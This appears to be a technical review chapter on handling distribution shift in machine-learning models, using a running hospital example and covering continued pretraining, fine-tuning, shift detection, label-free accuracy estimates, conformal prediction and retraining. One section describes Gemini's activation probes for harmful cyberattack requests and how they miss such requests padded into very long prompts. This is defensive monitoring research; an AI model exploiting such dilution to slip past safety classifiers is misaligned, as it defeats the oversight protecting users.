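A self-supervised task takes its answers from the inputs. Many language models learn by predicting hidden words, so developers can continue this training on text from the target domain and then fine-tune the model on labelled examples.

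The standard early study is by Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They started from RoBERTa, a language model trained on 160 gigabytes of general English text, and continued its training in two ways. One used a large body of text from the same field, such as 2.68 million biomedical papers. The other used only the unlabelled texts of the task itself, which is much cheaper. As a control, they also continued training on text from an unrelated field. These are the F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right:

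| Task | No extra training | Same field | Task's own texts | Both | Unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| Film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Gains were generally larger in fields whose vocabulary differed more from RoBERTa's original training text. Training on text from an unrelated field lowered the score on five of the eight tasks and raised it on two. Some differences are uncertain because the partisan news test set had only 65 articles.

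These gains also can't be assumed to carry over to B, because Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labels from the same task they tested it on. In the WILDS 2.0 benchmark, where the labels came from other settings, using unlabelled text brought no clear improvement.

Continued training may help for reasons unrelated to the target data. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) compared sources of training text for a model that represents whole passages as lists of numbers. Scientific abstracts from other disciplines prepared the model for machine-learning abstracts better than Reddit posts did. But the Reddit posts also helped, mostly by teaching the model to represent passages at all. Without a control such as Reddit, a team could mistake that general benefit for adaptation to the target data.

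### Later results for and against

Newer models have gained less from continued pretraining. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. When each prompt included three worked examples, the medical version did better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. The study chose the best prompt for each model separately, so that the medical version could not appear better just because a prompt happened to suit it. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), also found little improvement on questions about real clinical notes.

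Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, continued training 16 language models on developers' discussions and bug reports. The average score on 20 software-engineering tasks rose from 71.0% to 72.9%, but few of the individual models' gains were consistent enough across tasks to be conclusive. Models that started with low scores gained the most, while two versions of the more recent Llama 3.2 hardly changed, perhaps because they had already learned most of the extra text's content in general training. Similarly, *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) found that adapting models to microscope images gave a small advantage early in fine-tuning, which soon disappeared.

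Fine-tuning on proxy data can still bring some gains. Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-ModernBERT*, raised a model's average F1 score on nine climate-related tasks from 73.5 to 76.3. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of three sources (academic text, web pages and text written by a language model), then merged the copies' parameters. A single model trained on all three sources together reached only 74.6.

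The machine-written text alone was about as useful as the academic text alone, with average scores of 74.5 and 74.4, despite being only about a ninth the size. Adding it to the academic text left the average almost unchanged, but the score for judging how specific a climate statement is rose from 67.3 to 69.5, and the score for recognising commitments fell from 68.7 to 66.1.

Very large gains are a reason to check the code. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) re-examined a study by Dani and Liebe of two models that detect seizures in recordings of brain activity. That study reported that self-supervised training on unlabelled recordings raised AUC by 36.2 points for one model and 29.5 for the other.

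By default, the released code adapted a network with random parameters and compared it with an unadapted pretrained network. For one of the two models, the random network happened to do much better on the test set, which contained only two patients. That advantage disappeared when Johny and Sankoorikal rotated the patients used for testing. For the other model, the code also read the wrong layer and left dropout on. After Johny and Sankoorikal corrected these faults, adaptation changed the scores by −0.6 and 0.01 points. Across 18 comparisons on two collections of recordings, the average effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points, and no positive effect was clearly different from zero.

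### Which layers to train

Fine-tuning can update all of a network's layers or only the last one, which turns the features into a prediction. Kumar and colleagues showed that updating all the layers can damage features needed for the target data. Their theory concerns a simple linear network.

Suppose the true risk score is the sum of two blood markers, and a pretrained network computes this sum as its only feature. The last layer multiplies the feature by a number v, which starts at 0. The second marker is always 0 in hospital C's data but varies in hospital B's.

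If only the last layer trains, v rises to 1 and the model is right for both markers. If all layers train, the first marker's weight inside the feature, b, changes along with v. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps v² − b² at its starting value of −1 and stops when v × b = 1, where the model fits C's data perfectly. At that point, v is 0.79 and b is 1.27. But the second marker's weight inside the feature is still 1, because C's data could not change it, so the model multiplies that marker by 0.79 and understates its effect at B by 21%.

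Training the last layer first avoids this. Once v reaches 1, no error remains on C's data, so training the other layers afterwards changes nothing. Real features are never perfect, but a good last layer still leaves less error, so later updates distort the features less.

Kumar and colleagues tested the three approaches on image datasets with ten shifts:

| Layers trained | Accuracy on cases like the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on shifted cases |
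|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem. Even with the stopping point and step size chosen using target labels, training all layers reached 61.3% on shifted cases, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone. Training all layers did better on the two shifts where the new images closely resembled the old, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor.

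*BIRD* (2025) still counts the two-stage method among the best-performing ways to keep a model robust during fine-tuning. Training only the last layer works in fewer cases. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) points out that a new last layer cannot repair features that do not suit the images, and that outlining fine details of tumours or detecting rare diseases often requires training more of the network. If B has the same kind of scanner as the hospitals whose images were used for pretraining, training the last layer may be enough. If its images are of a different kind, it probably needs both stages.

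### How long to train and what the model forgets

Error on proxy data usually keeps falling for a while after the model has begun to lose other abilities. Peña and Herbold measured such losses with a test of general English. Most models' scores changed little, and the changes averaged zero after training on 3.3 billion tokens of software text. But one model, ModernBERT large, scored 67.9% before the extra training, 69.0% after 2.9 billion tokens and 62.3% after 3.3 billion. These scores come from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the drop, but they suggest that a model can deteriorate quickly after a long period of stability.

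B can watch for this by testing each saved version on labelled patients from A. A fall in accuracy there is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't always mean the adaptation has gone wrong. If patients with the same record have a different risk at B than at A, a model that adapts correctly to B must become less accurate at A.

Several techniques limit forgetting. Developers can mix some original data into the new training set, or use learning without forgetting, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier predictions. They can also restrict how the model can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. *GAIN* (2026) is stricter and only makes existing features stronger or weaker, so it cannot create a feature that the original model lacks. When the language model GPT-2 Large was adapted to medical text, changes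 in its prediction loss on four unrelated subjects were spread about 2.5 times as widely with LoRA as with GAIN.

### Short prompts as a proxy for long ones in Gemini

Proxy data with correct labels can still fail because of the model's design, as Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows. The company uses probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. But users can send prompts of around a million tokens (words or parts of words), and training on such prompts takes a lot of computation. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts.

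The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 harmful conversations. The long test prompts were close to the maximum length, and the ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. They excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 harmful long prompts because the requests in them also appeared in the short training data, and a probe might have memorized them.

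A harmful request remains harmful however much code surrounds it, so the labels still apply to long prompts. The problem was how probes combine information. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but almost −1 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but enough irrelevant ones can still outweigh them.

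The design that the researchers selected calculates a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j)

Here v_j is a token's score, α_j is its weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens ending at position t. In the example, the result is 10 at either length.

| Classifier | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
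|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Highest single-token scores (20 sets of weights) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also covers short prompts and conversations, and it penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

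The fifth row shows the danger of relying on a maximum score. If each token in ordinary text has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to set off an alarm, and the chances are independent, a 200-token prompt will almost never set one off, but a 900,000-token prompt will do so 59% of the time. Averaging scores over ten tokens makes these false alarms rarer.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad reliability needs varied training data as well as a suitable design. The clearest evidence about training data comes from the attention probe trained on long prompts, which performed slightly better overall than the new design. But training that probe took 22 times the resources, so the new design achieved most of the benefit with far less.

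Redesigning the probe may help less with other kinds of shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared probes on changes of dataset and task and found little difference in robustness between designs, except that linear probes could be much less robust. The ten-token window worked on long prompts because the researchers knew what was going wrong and could design around it, but failures after a change of task seldom have such a specific cause.

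The researchers also combined a probe with a larger model. The probe classified the cases to which it gave very low or very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and a combination of this kind cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the researchers used the test results to find the best way to divide the cases.

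Combining a probe with Flash can correct only the cases where the probe's score is uncertain. The ordinary attention probe would probably have gained much less from this on long prompts, because it can give a harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt a confidently harmless score, and the prompt would then not be sent to Flash.

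## Estimating accuracy and withholding predictions

Hospital B needs to know whether its model, adapted or not, still works on current patients. Whether the data have changed and whether the model has become less accurate are separate questions. If B starts to admit more young patients, whose outcomes are easier to predict, the data change but accuracy rises. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with low blood pressure, the admission records look the same but the predictions get worse. A change that lowers the model's accuracy is called a harmful shift.

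### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two samples if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of running such tests on images. An image has thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods first reduced it to a short list of numbers. The best list overall was the set of class probabilities that the deployed model already produces:

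1. Run the model on held-out source cases and on recent target cases.
2. For each class, find the probability at which the share of source cases below it differs most from the share of target cases below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test converts this gap into a p-value.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division allows for the extra false alarms that come from running several tests.

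This method detected simulated shifts 47% of the time with 100 target images and 79% of the time with 10,000. A classifier trained to distinguish source images from target images detected them 21% and 67% of the time, respectively.

Harmless changes set off some of the alarms. MNIST's official training and test sets are supposedly a random split, but they triggered an alarm because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Another alarm came from photographs that showed objects from one side in the source data and from the other side in the target data, although the classifier was just as accurate on the new views.

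*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, after some delay, although the model's average AUC over 14 conditions hardly changed. Kore and colleagues still consider such alarms a useful prompt to re-evaluate a model. An average can also hide larger changes in the scores for individual conditions, as happened when they altered the mix of hospital sites.

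Whether a test raises an alarm depends heavily on the sample size. In the Ontario data, samples of 500 X-rays were too small to detect any of the simulated increases in the share of men, while samples of 4,000 revealed an increase of 40%. A small clinic may need months to take that many X-rays. Very large samples can raise alarms about differences too small to matter. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, two samples of 100,000 will usually reveal a difference of ten weeks in average age, which is unlikely to affect the model.

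The changes a test detects also depend on what it compares. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitored language models that choose between fixed options in *SHIFT-JEV*. A test that compared how often the models predicted each class in windows of 50 cases detected 95% to 99% of changes in class frequencies. Detectors based on confidence or internal features missed these changes.

No test on a model's inputs or outputs can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so these tests would miss B's new treatment.

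### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy without labels. The simplest, average confidence, takes the mean of the probabilities that the model gives its predicted outcomes. If the probability is 90% for half of the patients and 70% for the other half, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Difference of confidence starts from the accuracy measured at A and subtracts the fall in average confidence between A and B. If accuracy at A is 85%, and average confidence falls from 90% at A to 84% at B, the estimated accuracy at B is 79%.

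Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Measure the model's error on held-out source cases, for example 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, for example 70%.
3. Use the share of target cases below 70% confidence as the estimated target error.

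If 18% of B's patients fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

Two other methods don't average confidence directly. One trains a second model on the same data with different random starting values, and takes the share of target cases on which the two models disagree as the error rate. The other is importance weighting, here in a version that weights source cases to match the target's distribution of confidence. Garg and colleagues compared all five after recalibrating the models on source data. The figures are the average gaps, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy:

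| Method | What it presumes | New ImageNet photographs | Amazon reviews | Familiar kinds of animal | New kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model is calibrated in the target | 6.0 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Difference of confidence | Any overconfidence is equal in both settings | 5.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| Importance weighting | Predictions with equal confidence are right equally often in both settings | 6.5 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
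| Disagreement | The models disagree as often as they are wrong | 6.2 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| ATC | The source threshold still marks off the right share of cases | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.5 |

ATC was the most accurate method in each column, but all the methods did badly when the target data contained kinds of animal missing from the training data. B might have the same problem with a group of patients whom A never treated.

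Garg and colleagues explain ATC's success with a simple example. A model uses one reliable feature and one that tends to accompany the outcome in the source data. The model makes mistakes only when the second feature suggests the wrong outcome, which are also the cases where its confidence can be low. If such cases become twice as common, the error rate and the share of cases below the threshold both double, so the estimate remains correct. But if the reliable feature also covers a narrower range in the target data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

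They also prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if an assumption about the shift determines p(y|x) in the target. For example, the sepsis model's 24% flag rate at B implies an error rate of 12% if sepsis is twice as common, and 18% if false alarms have risen. If flagged and unflagged patients have the same risks as at A, the error rate is 14.5%, which is also the average-confidence estimate if the model is calibrated at A.

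Recent work has tried to make accuracy estimates depend less on the model's own predictions. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence became less reliable as the mix of predicted classes moved away from the mix in the training data. An estimate based on optimal transport was less affected because it used the training class frequencies as its reference. Using that reference is reasonable only if the true frequencies have stayed similar.

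### An alarm based on disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that is meant to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. It looks for cases where models that all fit the source data would disagree. The source data don't determine the right prediction for these cases, so the deployed model is more likely to get them wrong.

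1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the scores for each class, instead of a single score. The deployed model averages over this distribution to make its predictions.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw a batch of m held-out source cases. For each case, draw a set of scores from the distribution, convert the scores to probabilities, and draw a class from those. Record the share of cases in which the drawn class differs from the deployed model's prediction. Repeat this 5,000 times and keep the highest share. Do the same for 1,000 batches.
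3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same maximum for m unlabelled target cases. Raise an alarm if it reaches the 90th percentile of the 1,000 source values.

The statistic for one batch is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷ_i(k) ≠ ȳ_i]

where ȳ_i is the deployed model's prediction for case i, ŷ_i(k) is the class drawn for it in the k-th repetition, and 1[…] is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. If 900 of the 1,000 source batches have a maximum below 30%, a batch from B sets off the alarm at 30% or more.

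About 10% of batches will set off the alarm even if nothing has changed, so a hospital that checks once a week should expect about five false alarms a year. A stricter percentile would reduce false alarms but also miss a larger share of harmful shifts. After calibration, the method needs no training data, so B can run it without access to A's patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart-disease records from other hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test images, and tumour slides from a new hospital. The table gives the share of harmful shifts detected.

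| Method | Cases per batch | Heart disease | New CIFAR images | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M | 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M | 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Detectron | 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier that tells source from target | 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Two-sample test on model outputs | 50 | 46% | 12% | 87% |

Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, did better than D3M on two of the three shifts with batches of 50, but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune a model during deployment. D3M's results also varied widely between training runs. Its 69% on heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 points.

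The most relevant test for hospital B used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within fourteen days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M seldom raised an alarm, while the other detectors did so more often. In a second test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied to groups that included more and more patients over 85. Its performance fell, and all the detectors, including D3M, detected the change. That shift was extreme, since 0.8% of the younger group died, compared with 7.8% of the older group.

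These detection rates are probably higher than a hospital would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings that detected the harmful shifts well, which required knowing which shifts were harmful. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on source data. B could check its false-alarm rate before deployment, but it could not tune the method on failures that had not happened yet.

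The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so the method does not protect against the new treatment. It can also miss a harmful shift if models that fit the source data disagree at least as much on that data as on the target data. A more accurate starting model makes this less likely, because fewer alternative models fit the source data equally well.

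An alarm can be correct even when no better model is possible. If B admits more patients whose true risk is close to 50%, disagreement rises and accuracy falls, but even a perfect risk model would often mispredict their outcomes.

### Population changes and faulty data

A change in the records can come from the patients or from the software that prepares their data. Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormal blood test and 20% of those patients die, compared with 2% of the others. B's link to the laboratory then fails for half of all patients, and the software fills the gaps with a normal value. Only 10% of patients now appear abnormal, so the population looks healthier. Reweighting A's data to match B's would give an estimated death rate of 3.8%. The true rate is still 5.6%, and the estimate is too low because patients recorded as normal now have a 4% risk of death rather than 2%.

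Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this problem with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They simulated two changes that make users look less active. In one, users really listened less. In the other, a failed join between database tables set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. They then estimated the model's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the error of each estimate:

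| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that a recorded value means the same as before, which is true when users become less active but false when the join fails. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not, which is false when users become less active. When both changes happened at once, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either method.

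Leest and colleagues propose treating the two sources of change separately. Engineers can use logs from the data pipeline to identify which step failed and which cases it affected. They can then reproduce the fault in labelled reference data and adjust that data for changes in the population, using information that the fault has not affected. The model's score on this modified data estimates its current performance, and its score without the fault shows how much a repair would improve performance. For B, this means replacing the blood test result with a normal value for half of A's patients and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

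In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved the estimates. But the approach depends on noticing the fault. If the logs don't record that the laboratory link failed, B may still treat missing results as a sign of healthier patients.

### What a few true labels buy

A random sample of true labels avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose doctors review the charts of 200 randomly chosen patients at B and find that the model was right about 160 of them, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is

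1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. This holds whatever kind of shift has occurred, including concept drift, provided that the doctors' labels are correct and the patients are a random sample of those B wants to know about. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Such an estimate differs from the true accuracy by about 2.3 points on average. ATC, which uses no labels, did about as well on new ImageNet photographs, but its average gap was 14.5 points for new kinds of animal. The average gap for an audit of 200 cases is at most 2.8 points, whatever the model's accuracy.

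Audits estimate sensitivity less precisely when the outcome is rare. If 10% of patients have sepsis, a sample of 200 includes about 20 of them, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Audits also can't detect recent faults when labels take time to arrive. For the fourteen-day model, the latest patients with complete labels arrived two weeks ago, so an audit would miss a fault that began yesterday.

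Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a classifier most confidently assigns to the target. This can quickly reveal that a model fails on a new kind of patient, while a random sample may include only a few such patients. But accuracy on these unusual cases doesn't measure accuracy on all of B's patients, so B may want to keep some labels for a random sample.

Prediction-powered inference, which Lee and colleagues adapted to label shift, can make a random sample more precise. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, write the estimate in a form equivalent to

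estimate = labelled average + ω × (average prediction over all cases − average prediction over labelled cases)

To estimate an error rate, the labelled average can be the share of audited predictions that were wrong, and the predictions can be the model's estimated chances of being wrong. Suppose that 20% of the 200 audited predictions were wrong, and that the model's average estimated chance of error is 14% for these patients and 15% for all 10,000 recent patients. The audited patients were therefore slightly easier to predict than average, so with ω set to 1 the estimate rises by one percentage point to 21%. The model is overconfident, but this bias affects both averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

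The analyst estimates the best ω from the labelled cases. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the variance is then

variance = (variance from labels alone) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual errors. If ρ is 0.5, the margin of error in the example falls from 5.5 to 4.8 points, as if the doctors had reviewed about 265 charts. If ρ is 0.9, it falls to 2.5 points. If the predictions are useless, ω approaches zero and the audit is as precise as before.

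In large samples, using the predictions therefore never makes an audit less precise and can make it more precise. Zou and colleagues extend the method to true-positive rates, false-positive rates and AUC. The basic version requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution, but they also give versions that allow for covariate shift, such as when the audited patients are older than the rest.

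### Wider prediction sets

B can respond to an alarm without changing the model, which matters if the model is locked. B can withhold some predictions and refer those patients to a doctor, or use conformal prediction to replace single predictions with sets of plausible outcomes.

Suppose a model predicts the length of a patient's stay, and B wants a range that includes the true length for 90% of patients. The usual procedure is to take 99 held-out patients from A, calculate how many days each prediction was off by, and sort these errors. If the 90th smallest is three days, the range for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus three days. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors (the 99 plus their own), so the range includes the true value at least 90% of the time. This works for any model, though a poor one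 gives wide ranges.

At B, the new patient comes from a different population. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each held-out patient's error a weight:

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

Here w is the importance weight and x is the new patient's record. The method gives the remaining weight to the new patient, whose true error is unknown and is therefore treated as infinitely large. The range then extends to the error at which the weights add up to 90%.

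In the earlier example, 10% of A's patients and half of B's are old. If the errors are spread evenly from 0 to 4 days for young patients and from 0 to 10 days for old ones, ordinary conformal prediction gives a range of plus or minus 3.8 days, which would include the true value for only 67% of B's patients. Weighting widens the range to plus or minus about 8 days, which includes the true value for 90% of them.

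Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the range C(x) satisfies

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is 10% in this example. The proof requires covariate shift, support overlap and known importance weights. In 5,000 random splits of NASA measurements of aerofoil noise, ordinary 90% ranges included the true value 82.2% of the time under a simulated covariate shift. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, but with more variation between splits, because a few heavily weighted cases determined the range. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift that uses ratios of class frequencies.

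The guarantee holds only on average over all patients. In the example, a range of 8 days includes the true value for every young patient but only 80% of old ones. The guarantee is also an average over the held-out samples that B might have used, so an unlucky sample can give ranges that are too narrow for every later patient. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that aiming for a higher coverage level than necessary gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for the sample B actually has.

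*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the weights are known, but B has to estimate them. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) finds that the method can fail badly when weights are unbounded or estimated from data, and recommends capping them and setting a slightly higher coverage target. In the example, capping the weights at 2 narrows the range to 6.5 days and lowers coverage to about 82%. Raising the target from 90% to 95% then widens the range to about 8.3 days and brings coverage to 91%.

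The method can give an infinitely wide range for a patient unlike any at A. With 1,000 held-out patients whose weights total 1,000, this happens when the new patient's own weight exceeds about 111. The held-out patients then provide too little relevant evidence to rule out any value, and B should refer the patient to a doctor. For a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis, the equivalent is a set that contains both answers.

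### Abstaining with a certified error rate

Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that a set with only one answer is safe to act on. A method can achieve 90% coverage overall while its single-answer sets are wrong much more often than 10% of the time. B needs a different procedure to control errors among the predictions that staff see.

Saeed and colleagues use one called Learn-then-Test. Their language models choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's request. A separate risk score estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, and the model answers only if the score is below a threshold. To choose the threshold for a target error rate of 10%:

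1. Fit the risk score and list candidate thresholds, from strictest to most permissive, on one half of the labelled calibration data.
2. On the other half, count the errors among the cases that the strictest threshold would let the model answer.
3. Calculate a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate. The threshold passes if the bound is below 10%.
4. Move to the next threshold, stop at the first failure, and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the model answers nothing.

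With 100 answered cases, the test allows at most five errors, which give an upper bound of about 9% on the error rate. A sixth error raises the bound to just over the 10% limit. If deployment cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the true error rate among answers is at most 10%, with at least 90% probability.

The guarantee does not cover an unforeseen shift. Saeed and colleagues tested nine shifted datasets with three training runs each, giving 27 tests for each of two models:

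| Rule, with a 10% error target | Small model: answered | Error among answers | Tests above 10% | Larger model: answered | Error among answers | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, certified | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Unweighted conformal sets with one answer | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

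The learned score did better than the highest probability, possibly because it also uses the number of options and the gap between the top two. Its calibration data included two other shifts, so it was calibrated partly on unfamiliar cases. Using a detector to apply a stricter threshold only to unfamiliar inputs made little difference. Applying that threshold to every input led to fewer violations, three for the small model and two for the larger one, but Saeed and colleagues found this after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

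A low error target can make a system withhold almost every prediction. At a target of 5%, the system with separate thresholds answered none of the shifted inputs when it used the small model and 1.4% when it used the larger one. The calibration sets were too small to certify an error rate that low. A threshold needs at least 45 answered cases to pass at 5%, even if every answer is correct.

Abstention also moves work to people. If B's model withholds 40% of its predictions for 1,000 patients a month, doctors must assess 400 patients without it. Their diagnoses provide new labels, but only for the patients whose predictions were withheld, so B still needs to audit a random sample of the rest.

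Confidence may be a poor guide to which patients to refer. On two of the shifted datasets, the small model got 30% to 60% of answers wrong among the 5% it was most confident in. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, the full system abstained on only about 40% of cases. A model at B could likewise give a confident answer for a patient with a new virus. If doctors at B know such a virus is circulating, they can refer every patient with matching symptoms, regardless of the model's confidence.

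## Retraining when labels arrive late

Retraining on new labels is the general remedy for concept drift. If a treatment halves the risk for patients with low blood pressure, for example, hospital B can detect the change from new labels but not from its admission records. Retraining works only if the labels eventually arrive and conditions change slowly compared with the label delay.

Suppose a model loses 0.5 percentage points of accuracy for every month between its newest training cases and the patients it assesses, and labels take six months to arrive. A newly retrained model is then 3 points less accurate than one trained on current outcomes would be. With retraining every three months, this gap grows from 3 to 4.5 points before the next release and averages 3.75. With monthly retraining, it grows from 3 to 3.5 points and averages 3.25. Monthly retraining therefore reduces the average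 gap by half a point, while the label delay accounts for 3 points under either schedule.

For a loss of r points a month, a delay of τ months and an interval of Δ months between retrainings,

average gap = r (τ + Δ/2)

The best interval also depends on what retraining costs. Suppose the model assesses 1,000 patients a month, so that each month of age adds five errors a month, and B considers one retraining as costly as 40 errors. The monthly cost, counted in errors, is then

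5τ + 5Δ/2 + 40/Δ

The total is lowest when the retraining interval Δ is four months. With a six-month delay, that total is 50 errors: 30 from the delay, 10 from the wait between retrainings and 10 from the retraining itself. The delay does not affect the best interval, because no schedule can reduce the errors it causes. B may therefore gain more from reporting outcomes faster than from retraining more often.

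The calculation assumes a steady decline. If a disease behaves differently in summer and winter and labels take six months, a model retrained only on the newest labels will always be fitted to the wrong season. B would do better to train on a full year of data, with the date as an input.

### What to do while waiting for labels

Measured losses are less regular than those in the example. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on streams of images in which each batch's labels arrived a fixed number of steps late. When the task was to identify where a photograph was taken, accuracy was 20.2% without delay, 15.8% with a delay of ten steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. The first ten steps caused about half of the loss. Cutting the delay from 100 steps to 50 recovered only 1.1 percentage points, so getting labels somewhat sooner may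 help little when they are very late.

More computation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Botos and colleagues also tried 12 methods that train on the newer, unlabelled images, including self-supervised learning and test-time adaptation. With the same computing budget, none did better than training on the late labels alone.

Their own method did. It keeps a memory of old labelled images and chooses which to train on:

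1. Predict the class of each new, unlabelled image.
2. Find the stored images whose true label is that class.
3. Sample from them, favouring those whose features are most similar to the new image's.
4. Train on the sampled images and their true labels.

In some tests this closed the whole gap. Like importance weighting, it helps when familiar kinds of case become more or less common. It cannot help with B's new treatment, because the stored labels reflect the risk before that treatment was introduced.

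A case whose outcome is still unknown also provides information. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) gives the example of a website visitor who has bought nothing by the seventh day and is therefore less likely to buy at all. Suppose a patient at B has a 20% risk of dying within fourteen days, and half of such deaths occur in the first four. If the patient is alive after four days, the remaining risk is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. Instead of waiting ten more days, B could train on this patient as a death with weight 0.11 and a survival with weight 0.89. This assumes the timing of deaths has not changed. If the new treatment postpones deaths without preventing them, the early figures will make it look better than it is.

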